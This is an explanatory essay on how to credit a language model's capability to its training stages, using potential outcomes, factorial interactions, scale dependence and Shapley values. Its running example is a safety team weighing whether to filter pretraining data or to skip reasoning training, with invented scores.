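# Which training stage caused a capability? Counterfactual attribution when stages interact

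## Training stages and what it means to credit one of them

Developers train a large language model in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage after the first starts from the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) that the previous stage produced, so the finished model depends on every stage. Attributing a capability to a stage means saying how much of the capability is due to that stage.

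Suppose a developer's new model can help with a hazardous laboratory task that its earlier models could not. The task requires specialist knowledge, which very likely came from scientific text in pretraining, the first and longest stage. It also requires long chains of correct reasoning, and the developer recently added a stage that trains for this. Someone on the safety team asks which stage is responsible. The answer would help the team decide whether to remove documents from the pretraining data or change the reasoning training, since it may not have the resources to do both. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asks the same question about any deployed model that succeeds or fails, and calls the problem accountability attribution.

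### What each stage does

Pretraining starts with random weights and trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in running text. Formally, it raises the sum over positions t of log P(x_t | x_<t), the log-probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. This stage uses most of the compute. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights (for this model, an average of the last few copies). The checkpoint holds most of the final model's knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant.

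*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that mid-training has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. It is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, and it uses more specialised data mixed with some of the general corpus. In this phase, the K2-Horizon team kept the next-token objective for about 1.9 trillion more tokens, chose the data more carefully, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a much shorter phase of 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion of pretraining. Its data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training, so the model gets some training in reasoning before any stage labelled as reasoning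 training. The checkpoint at the end of mid-training is the base model, and all training after it is post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate selected demonstrations, each pairing a prompt x with a response y. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the SFT objective as the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), which is the pretraining objective restricted to response tokens. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the demonstrations contain long thinking traces. SFT produces a checkpoint that responds in the style of its demonstrations. In Olmo 3, the next stage is preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses.

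Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, rather than on text to imitate. The model writes an attempt, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training raises the expected reward (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). One reason to prefer such checks, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), is that they remove the need for a separate reward model, whose errors could swamp the training signal. The Mellum2 team starts RL from the SFT checkpoint and deploys the RL checkpoint.

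A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, they all score the same, so there is nothing to reinforce. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92% of the time. What RL can strengthen therefore depends a good deal on the checkpoint it starts from.

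The order of post-training stages varies too. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team ran RL directly on the mid-trained checkpoint, once for each of five domains, then merged the weights of the five resulting models and applied SFT. The Olmo team released a variant, RL-Zero, with no SFT. "The effect of RL" can therefore mean different things in these pipelines.

### What the score measures

Any claim about how much a stage contributed needs a number. We use a capability score, Y, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes when the prompts, grader and number of attempts are held constant.

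The choice of grader alone can change how much improvement a training stage appears to produce. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after a short RL run on mathematics. Under a strict grader, which required the right answer inside the answer tags used in training, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Under a lenient grader, which looked only for the right answer, it changed much less. Most of the early gain came from formatting, as the share of responses with the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Longer training improved more than formatting, since 2,000 further steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

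The number of attempts matters as much. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and before RL the model solves each with probability 0.1, so pass@1 is 10% and pass@64 is 99.9%. If the model always solves one problem and never the other after RL, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@64 falls to 50%.

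In practice, evaluators estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, at least as many as k, and counting the c correct ones. They compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimator because putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula consistently underestimates pass@k.

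Real models show a milder version of the two-problem case. Zhou applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on olympiad-level mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the normal variation between runs. RL's measured effect therefore depends on the metric. On an easier test, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.1%, and pass@256, which had little room to improve, rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. Yue and colleagues found across several model families that RL-trained models score higher at k = 1 but base models overtake them as k grows. They concluded that RL makes solutions the base model could already reach more likely and adds no new ones.

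That conclusion may not carry over to every kind of task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a search tool on questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. The base model and the RL-trained model were nearly level with one attempt, but with 64 attempts the RL model solved 81 questions out of 100 and the base model 77. This evidence is thin, because the RL model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

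Guessing can also inflate pass@k. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its evaluation because a model that tries enough options will hit the right one. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems in one set that the base model could solve, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems. For hazardous tasks, the choice of k partly reflects an assumption about the user. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gets something close to pass@1, whereas someone who can test many answers and discard the failures gets closer to pass@k.

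### The model that would have existed

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to a patient who takes the drug, and Y(0) is what would have happened to the same patient without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Zhang, Du and colleagues apply this definition to training by treating a stage as the treatment. Y(1) is then the score of the actual model, and Y(0) is the score of a model trained without that stage's updates but with all the others.

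The later stages still run in that second history, but they start from different weights and may produce different results. So the change in score between the checkpoints before and after a stage is generally not the stage's effect on the finished model, unless that stage is the last one.

Unlike a doctor, a developer can go back and run the alternative history, though doing so takes time and compute. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining and mid-training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about 9. A laboratory of that size can redo the last RL run, but changing pretraining means repeating nearly everything. Results also vary by chance even when the recipe stays the same. Zhou ran one RL recipe three times with different random seeds and got pass@1 scores of 24.3%, 25.1% and 26.0%, so "the model that would have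 existed" is a small range of models.

The word "without" raises a further difficulty. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the whole pipeline as nested functions, post[mid[pre[random]]]. If "pre" is removed, the later stages start from a random network. Such a network produces gibberish, so the checker in RL returns 0 for practically every attempt, and the final score on any hard task will be close to zero. Pretraining then gets credit for nearly the whole score, and it would get the same credit for chess, French and chemistry. That result is true, but it doesn't help a safety team decide which documents to remove.

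A useful comparison needs a reference version, meaning a definite alternative to the stage as it was. The developer might skip the stage, shorten it, or filter or replace its data. Epidemiologists recognized this requirement long ago. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* asks for a list of the possible actions, including doing nothing, before anyone speaks of an effect. In a well-known dispute about obesity, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman hold that the effect of having a normal weight is ill defined until someone specifies how people reached it, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes them but disagrees, because their view would rule out obesity as a cause at all. Training is an easier case because a developer can specify the alternative exactly. For "pretraining without the hazardous documents",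 the developer must still specify whether other text replaces those documents or the run is simply shorter.

The effect credited to RL depends on what the RL model is compared with. Zhai and colleagues also used SFT to train their base model on demonstrations for the same 200 problems that they used for RL, and this version solved 73 of the 100 two-step questions. The RL model solved 4 more questions than the base model with no further training and 8 more than the SFT model, and both are correct measures of RL's effect.

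### Two stages, four models

With two stages, each in two versions, there are four models to compare. Y(a,b) is the score of the model trained with version a of the earlier stage and version b of the later one, where 1 is the version under study and 0 is the reference version. In the running case, the earlier stage is pretraining, on either the full corpus or one with the hazardous topic filtered out by the developer, and the later stage is reasoning RL, which the developer either runs or skips. An experiment that trains every combination has a crossed, or factorial, design. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) treats the general case of k factors with two versions each, which gives 2^k combinations, so three stages require eight models.

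Here is the table with invented scores, in per cent:

| | RL skipped (b = 0) | Reasoning RL (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining (a = 0) | Y(0,0) = 10 | Y(0,1) = 25 |
| Full pretraining (a = 1) | Y(1,0) = 30 | Y(1,1) = 45 |

The *removal effect* of a stage is the score the finished pipeline loses when the developer returns that stage to its reference version. For pretraining it is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 45 − 25 = 20 points, and for RL it is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 45 − 30 = 15. The *addition effect* is the score gained by changing one stage while the other stays at its reference version. For pretraining it is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 30 − 10 = 20, and for RL it is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 25 − 10 = 15.

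The *interaction* is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), here 45 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 0. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same expression for patients who receive two treatments, one or neither. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the interaction contrast and describes it as the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other. It equals a stage's removal effect minus its addition effect, and it is the same for both stages.

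If the interaction is zero, the safety team can assign credit easily. Pretraining on the hazardous documents adds 20 points with or without RL, RL adds 15 points to either base model, and together they account for the full 35-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells. Any sensible rule for dividing the credit, including the Shapley value, gives 20 points to pretraining and 15 to RL. If the interaction is not zero, removal and addition effects differ by exactly that amount.

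Ordinary development does not fill every cell of the table. Suppose the earlier stage is mid-training, with "skipped" as its reference version. A developer who saves checkpoints can score the model before mid-training, after it, and after RL, which gives Y(0,0), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). The missing cell is Y(0,1), the score after RL for a model that skipped mid-training, and someone has to train that model on purpose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes such a run. Its two RL runs used the same prompts in the same order with the same seed, and differed only in whether the starting checkpoint had gone through mid-training. The average reward during RL was 0.308 with mid-training and 0.295 without. This gap is small, and it was measured during training rather than on the finished models. The researchers also tested both models on software tasks before and after RL, which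 fills all four cells.

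## Why the question has no single answer when stages depend on each other

In the earlier table, reasoning training added 15 points to either base model, so the safety team could divide the credit without an argument. A task that needs specialist knowledge and long reasoning at the same time is unlikely to work like that. Better reasoning does little for a model that lacks the facts, and a model that has the facts may still go wrong halfway through a long procedure. These scores, also invented, are closer to what one would expect:

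| Success rate, % (invented) | No reasoning training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| No hazardous knowledge (filtered pretraining) | 2 | 6 |
| Hazardous knowledge (full pretraining) | 10 | 50 |

The model trained with both stages scores 50% and the model trained with neither scores 2%, a gain of 48 points. The interaction is 50 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 36 points, so three quarters of the gain appears only when the model has both stages.

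### Shares that sum to 175% or to 25%

Filtering the hazardous documents out of pretraining would take the finished model from 50% to 6%, and skipping the reasoning training would take it to 10%. The addition effects, which come from adding only the documents or only the reasoning training to the model with neither, are much smaller.

| Points (share of the 48-point gain) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Sum |
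|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 44 (92%) | 40 (83%) | 84 (175%) |
| Addition effect | 8 (17%) | 4 (8%) | 12 (25%) |

With two stages, the removal effects always sum to the gain plus the interaction (48 + 36 = 84), and the addition effects sum to the gain minus the interaction (48 − 36 = 12). Removing either stage loses the 36 interaction points, so the removal effects count them twice. The addition effects omit them because neither stage produces them alone. The gap between the two totals can grow with the number of stages. If the score is zero whenever any of five stages is missing, each stage has a removal share of 100% and an addition share of zero.

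A developer can make the shares sum to 100% by adding the stages one at a time. If knowledge is added first, it gets 8 points and reasoning gets 40. If reasoning is added first, it gets 4 points and knowledge gets 44. Either way, the 36 points go to whichever stage comes last. Anyone who tests checkpoints during training sees the score rise from 10% to 50% in the reasoning stage, and will probably credit that stage with nearly everything. The Shapley value averages each stage's share over the two orders.

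Stages can also duplicate each other. Suppose the hazardous documents are in both the pretraining and the mid-training data, and the finished model scores 50% if it saw them in either stage and 6% if it saw them in neither. Removing one copy leaves the score at 50%, so both removal effects are zero, while both addition effects are 44 points. A team that filtered one stage at a time would conclude that the documents did not matter.

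Removal and addition do rank the two stages in the same order. Knowledge contributes 4 points more under either method, because the difference is always Y(1,0) − Y(0,1), the gap between the two models that have only one of the stages. With three or more stages, even the ranking can depend on the method.

### The scale of the score

Suppose the model with both stages had scored 30% instead of 50%. The interaction would be 30 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 16 percentage points. But knowledge would multiply the score by five and reasoning training would multiply it by three, whether or not the other was present. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the interaction is log 30 − log 10 − log 6 + log 2 = 0. Each stage then has a single share of the gain in logarithms, 59% for knowledge and 41% for reasoning.

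In real data, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) uses figures on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive in percentage points, at about 3 points. It is negative in ratios, because the two exposures together multiplied the risk by 41, which is less than the product of their separate ratios (more than 50). The tutorial also notes that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale conveys very little.

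The decision being made often determines which scale to use. In the tutorial's example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses would cure three extra people in that group and five in the second. A safety team that wants to prevent as many successful attempts as possible should likewise compare changes in percentage points.

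The interaction also depends on the number of attempts. If the rates in the invented table apply equally to every task and a user gets 20 attempts at each one, the pass@k formula gives scores of 33% with neither stage, 71% with reasoning only, 88% with knowledge only and almost 100% with both. The interaction goes from +36 points to −26, which means that stages that depend heavily on each other when the user has one attempt partly substitute for each other when the user has 20. The removal shares now sum to 62% and the addition shares to 138%.

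Some interactions remain under any order-preserving change of scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how one maps onto the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues summarise the rule he took from measurement theory. Interactions that cross over are "nonremovable", meaning no order-preserving change of scale can undo them, and the others are removable.

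By that rule, the interaction in the invented table is removable. Rescoring 2, 6, 10 and 50 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order and makes the interaction 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. But this treats the step from 10% to 50% as equal to the step from 2% to 6%, which makes little sense for counting successful attempts at something dangerous. The 36-point interaction therefore stands as a claim about how often the model succeeds, but claiming that the two stages interact in some underlying "capability" requires a separate argument for the choice of scale.

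Suppose instead that reasoning training lowered the score of the model without the knowledge from 2% to 1%, while still raising the other model's score from 10% to 50%. Any order-preserving scale would show a loss for the first model and a gain for the second, so no rescaling could make the two effects equal. Rescaling also can't make them equal if every model missing a stage scores exactly zero and only the model with all the stages succeeds. But both patterns are hard to establish when scores are this low. On a test of 100 tasks, 2% and 1% differ by one success, and a model that scores zero may have a small success rate that the test was too short to detect.

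### The reference version

The table compares the full corpus with a thoroughly filtered one, and reasoning training with none. A developer could reasonably choose other baselines. Suppose a reasoning run half as long would have produced a score of 35%, and a leaky filter that misses many of the hazardous documents would have left the score at 30% after full reasoning training. The finished model is the same in every row below.

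| Reference versions (invented) | Removal effect of knowledge | Removal effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough filter; reasoning skipped | 44 | 40 |
| Thorough filter; reasoning run halved | 44 | 15 |
| Leaky filter; reasoning skipped | 20 | 40 |

Knowledge is slightly ahead in the first row and far ahead in the second, and reasoning is ahead in the third. So the ranking depends on the reference version, even though it was the same for removal and addition. A team choosing between interventions should use reference versions it could build. If its filter leaks, the 44-point figure doesn't apply, because that figure assumes a filter that doesn't leak.

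### Earlier versions of the argument

Geneticists had this dispute decades ago, over how much of a human trait such as IQ is due to genes. Some took heritability, the share of a population's variation that goes with genetic differences, as a guide to how far schooling or medicine could change the trait. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, called this a fallacy. If two men both lay bricks, we can compare their work by counting each man's bricks, but if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense. When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

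Researchers usually respond by dividing up the variation across a population rather than a single outcome. The standard method, analysis of variance, splits the spread of scores into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. Lewontin objected that the result holds only for the population and environments studied, because it depends on how common each genotype and environment is.

In the invented table, the share of variance in scores that each stage explains depends on the mix of models. If the four models are equally common, knowledge accounts for 46% of the variance, reasoning training for 33% and the interaction for 22%. If instead nine in ten models had full pretraining, and half of the models on each corpus had reasoning training, the share for knowledge falls to 14% and the share for reasoning rises to 79%, although every score in the table is the same. If most existing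 models have seen roughly the same scientific text, post-training will account for most of the differences in a survey of them, no matter how much filtering out that text would have changed their scores.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the population with equal numbers, the variance is 371 squared points. If every model gets the full corpus, so that knowledge no longer varies, the variance rises to 400.

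He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. A crossed design produces the same kind of list for training stages. Few such lists existed even for animals, but he plotted one from Dobzhansky and Spassky's data on fruit-fly larval survival at three temperatures. Many of the lines for different genotypes crossed.

Adding up the separate effects of training stages can be a good first approximation for small changes, much as a first-order Taylor approximation is accurate close to the point of expansion. Removing a whole topic from pretraining is a large change, so an additive estimate based on small ones may be far off.

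Later writers criticised parts of Lewontin's paper. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that his examples do not clearly distinguish statistical effects from measurable factors. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that in a single case neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit, but thinks one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Like Lewontin, he thinks analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring this, and he suggests another measure in a follow-up paper.

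Epidemiologists met the same problem when counting cases of disease. *Causes* (Rothman, 1976) treats a disease as the result of component causes that are sufficient only in combination. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that smoking causes cancer only in people whose genes or past experience supply the other components. Each component is necessary to its combination, so removing any one prevents the case. The case therefore counts in full towards each component, and the shares of cases attributed to the components can sum to more than 100%.

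Suppose the invented rates come from 100 tasks, and neither stage ever makes the model fail a task it would otherwise solve. If there are no tasks for which either knowledge or reasoning would be enough by itself, the finished model's 50 successes divide into 2 that need neither, 8 that need only knowledge, 4 that need only reasoning and 36 that need both. If there are some such tasks, more than 36 need both. The lung cancer figures follow a similar pattern. For people with both exposures, removing smoking would eliminate 87% of the excess risk, and removing asbestos would eliminate 81%.

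Removal shares can add up to more than 100%, so subtracting one from 100% does not give the share due to everything else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes this mistake in breast cancer research, where the major risk factors account for about 25% of cases and some reports infer that the other 75% have no known cause. A team making the same mistake would see that hazardous documents account for 92% of a capability and leave only 8% for reasoning training, even though reasoning training has a removal share of 83%.

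Some causes have definite shares in an effect. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) begins with a particle that both gravity and electricity accelerate. Classical physics can say which contributes more, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. Whether shares exist therefore depends on how the particular causes combine. Nobody has a law that gives the separate contributions of pretraining and RL to a finished model and a rule for adding them. If researchers run a full crossed design and find no interaction, the stages' effects add, as the two forces do, over the range they tested.

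### Does post-training only elicit?

One simple answer is that pretraining supplies the capability and post-training only brings it out. Nathan Lambert defends a version of this idea in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay from the time of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. He argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours the base model already has. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then gains most of its speed by improving the aerodynamics during the season.

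He has evidence for this. His group raised the OLMoE Instruct model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of pretraining alone. He also notes that RL on a few thousand mathematics problems can far surpass supervised training on as many as 14.3 million examples. A few thousand problems seem unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so it probably had the skill before RL.

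Lambert rejects the stronger view that post-training mostly teaches style. He accepts that it can teach new skills, though it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so what he calls post-training includes some of the data that supplies knowledge.

Suppose he is right that, for the hazardous task, the base model with full pretraining contains everything the task requires and RL makes it usable. The model still succeeds 10% of the time before RL and 50% after, so skipping RL lowers its success rate by 40 percentage points. Elicitation describes how RL produces that gain. It also implies that RL should do little for a filtered base model, which has much less to elicit. Success after RL would then be low with filtered pretraining, Y(0,1), and high with full pretraining, Y(1,1). This pattern makes the shares ambiguous, so the elicitation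 view gives a reason to expect an interaction.

The view is more useful as an argument about which reference version to use. If good prompting or a few hundred demonstrations could bring the base model to 45%, then RL adds only 5 points to what a competent user could get without it. A team worried about people who have the base model's weights should make that comparison. Experiments can show whether the base model reaches 45% with these methods.

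### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

A separate literature on actual causation asks whether one event caused another in a case that has already happened. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. This test fails when there is a backup cause. If fire A burns down a house that fire B was about to reach, the house would have burned without A, but most people would still call A the cause. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, instead ask whether the outcome depends on the event under some contingency, such as firefighters arriving after A and before B. They allow only contingencies that do not interfere with the actual causal process.

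If the same documents appear in both pretraining and mid-training, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so by the simple test neither stage caused the success. But when the test is applied with the other copy absent, the success depends on the copy that remains, so each stage can qualify as a cause.

Which stages count as causes depends on which variables the analyst includes in the causal model. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both throws are causes if the model includes only the throws and the bottle breaking, but only Suzy's is a cause if the model also includes whose rock hits the bottle. Similarly, an analyst who includes the fact that the knowledge was in the weights before mid-training began may conclude that only pretraining was a cause.

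Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model is better. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that it makes judgments of actual causation somewhat subjective (*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, 2011). The definition of actual causation is also unsettled. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve formal definitions.

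The definition is less useful for the invented table. When a success needed both the knowledge and the reasoning, both count as causes under the definition. That is correct, but it doesn't help a team that has to choose one.

Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 5–4, each of the five winning voters has degree 1. Those five degrees sum to 5, so they are not shares of a single total.

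To apply this to the table, the team must first turn the score into a yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is "succeeds at least 20% of the time", both stages are decisive and each has degree 1. With a threshold of 8%, knowledge has degree 1 and reasoning has degree 0, because the model passes exactly when it has the knowledge. With a threshold of 5%, either stage is enough, so each has degree 1/2. The degrees reasonably measure how close each stage came to being decisive, but they depend on the threshold the team must choose.

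They define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. This applies to the developer, not to a training stage, so it may matter for liability but can't be used to divide the 48 points among the stages.

### Questions that have answers

The safety team's question is meaningful but underspecified. Once the team says which comparison it means, it can usually read the answer from the table. The same difficulty comes up in law. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several meanings of "A was a more important cause of C than was B" before considering whether courts could use such comparisons to apportion responsibility for harm.

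If the team wants to know what one change to the finished pipeline would do, it needs the removal effect, which Zhang and colleagues estimate for a skipped stage. The effect is 40 points for skipping reasoning training and 44 points for applying the thorough filter. A laboratory that already has a filtered base and is considering reasoning training needs the addition effect, which is 4 points. The filter alone keeps success below 10%, while skipping reasoning training alone leaves it at exactly 10%. Getting below 5% requires both applying the filter and skipping reasoning training.

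The team might also want to know why the new model can do something the previous one could not. If the previous model had the same pretraining but no reasoning stage, the whole 40-point difference comes from reasoning training. Filtering the documents would still lower the new model's score more than undoing the reasoning stage would. Lewontin made the same point about inherited metabolic disorders. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in a population and still respond to a simple change in the environment, so the factor that explains a difference may not be the best one to change.

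"With the rest held fixed" is also ambiguous, because when an earlier stage changes, only the recipe of the later stage can stay fixed. The 6% in the table is the score of a filtered model trained with the original reasoning recipe, whose problems were chosen for a model that knew more. If most of those problems are now too hard, RL will have little to reinforce. A developer releasing a filtered model would probably choose easier problems or train for longer, and the model might then reach 12%. In that case the filter would remove 38 points instead of 44, which is fewer than skipping the reasoning stage removes. The team has to decide whether to keep the original recipe or adapt it to the filtered model before anyone trains the fourth model.

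## Dividing credit with Shapley values when stages come in a fixed order

Once the team has scores for all four models, it can see what any single change to the pipeline would do. It may still want one number per stage, chosen so that the numbers add up to the whole gain. A company that buys scientific text from one supplier and reasoning problems from another might divide a payment this way, and people writing an incident report might need to explain where a capability came from. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

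### The formula and its axioms

Treat each stage as a player. For any set S of stages, let v(S) be the score of the model in which the stages in S have the version under study and all the others have their reference version. If N is the set of all n stages, the Shapley value of stage i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N \ {i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is a weight, which *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper that applies the formula to teams of language models, explains as the fraction of the n! possible orders in which the members of S come before i and the rest come after. The second bracket is what stage i adds when the stages in S are already in place. The Shapley value is therefore what i adds on joining, averaged over all orders.

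In the invented table (2% with neither stage, 10% with knowledge only, 6% with reasoning only, 50% with both), knowledge adds 8 points if it comes first and 44 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 26. Reasoning adds 4 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 22. This credits knowledge with 54% of the 48-point gain and reasoning with 46%.

An "order" here is the order in which stages switch from their reference version to the version under study, not the order of training. When reasoning switches first, the resulting model is Y(0,1), which the developer still trains in the normal sequence, with filtered pretraining and then reasoning training.

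*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four axioms and notes that only this rule satisfies all of them. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 48 points here. *Symmetry* gives equal shares to two stages that add the same amount to every combination of the others. The *null player* axiom gives nothing to a stage that never changes the score. *Additivity* requires that if a score is the sum of two other scores, such as points on a chemistry test and points on a biology test, each stage's share is the sum of its shares in the two. The paper uses a slightly stronger version of additivity, called linearity.

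Splitting the invented table's 48-point gain into three simpler tables shows what each axiom determines. In the first, knowledge adds 8 points and reasoning adds none, and in the second, reasoning adds 4 points and knowledge adds none. In the third, the gain is 36 points, but only when both stages are present. The null player axiom and efficiency give the 8 points to knowledge and the 4 to reasoning. The two stages are interchangeable in the third table, so symmetry gives each 18 points. Adding the shares, as additivity requires, gives knowledge 26 points and reasoning 22. Without symmetry, the other axioms would determine how to divide only 12 of the 48 points.

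The axioms do not determine the scale or the reference versions. If the same four scores are put on a logarithmic scale, knowledge gets 58% of the credit and reasoning gets 42%.

### Splitting the interactions

The same decomposition works for any number of stages, and game theorists call its pieces Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a single stage is its addition effect. The dividend of a pair is the interaction between its two stages when all other stages are at their reference versions. The dividend of three stages is what remains of their joint gain after subtracting the dividends of the single stages and the pairs.

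In any given order, a combination's whole dividend is credited to whichever of its members is added last. Over all possible orders, each member of a combination of k stages is the last of them to be added in 1/k of the orders. A stage's Shapley value is therefore its addition effect, plus half of each pairwise interaction it takes part in, plus a third of each three-way one, and so on.

Suppose the developer adds a mid-training phase on worked reasoning, and the reference version is to skip it. All eight scores below are invented, and the first four are repeated from the earlier table.

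| Stages present | Score, % | Stages present | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Mid-training | 4 |
| Knowledge | 10 | Knowledge and mid-training | 18 |
| Reasoning | 6 | Mid-training and reasoning | 12 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 50 | All three | 74 |

The pairwise interactions are 36 points for knowledge and reasoning, 6 for knowledge and mid-training, and 4 for mid-training and reasoning. The three-way interaction is 12. The 72-point gain then divides as follows.

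| | Addition effect | Halves of pairwise interactions | Third of three-way interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 18 + 3 | 4 | 33 |
| Mid-training | 2 | 3 + 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 18 + 2 | 4 | 28 |

Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015) observe in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* that we might consider players equals when nothing has any worth until all of them join. This supports an equal split of the 36-point part of the table, where the scores don't distinguish the two stages. An unequal split would have to rest on something else, such as what each stage cost or which came first.

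That is a reasonable argument for a division rule, but it isn't evidence that knowledge caused half of the capability, just as it wouldn't be evidence that Lewontin's mortar-maker built half the wall.

The equal split also depends on what counts as one stage. Suppose the developer's records list pretraining as two phases, and the model needs the documents from both before the knowledge is useful. The 36 points now require three stages, so each gets 12. The 8 points from knowledge alone require both phases of pretraining, so each phase gets 4. All three stages end up with 16 points. Reasoning training has dropped from 22 points to 16, and pretraining as a whole has risen from 26 to 32, although the finished model is the same. This is a practical problem for anyone comparing shares across developers, because researchers have no standard definition of mid-training.

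### Counting only the real order

Training stages run in a particular order, and a team may think only that order should count. In that case, knowledge gets 8 points and reasoning gets 40. Reasoning's share of the credit is 83%, compared with 46% when both orders count.

If every stage has "skipped" as its reference version, each share is the difference in score between two consecutive checkpoints. The developer then needs only the n + 1 scores from an ordinary run and trains nothing extra. Listing pretraining as two phases also no longer affects reasoning's share, which stays at 40 points.

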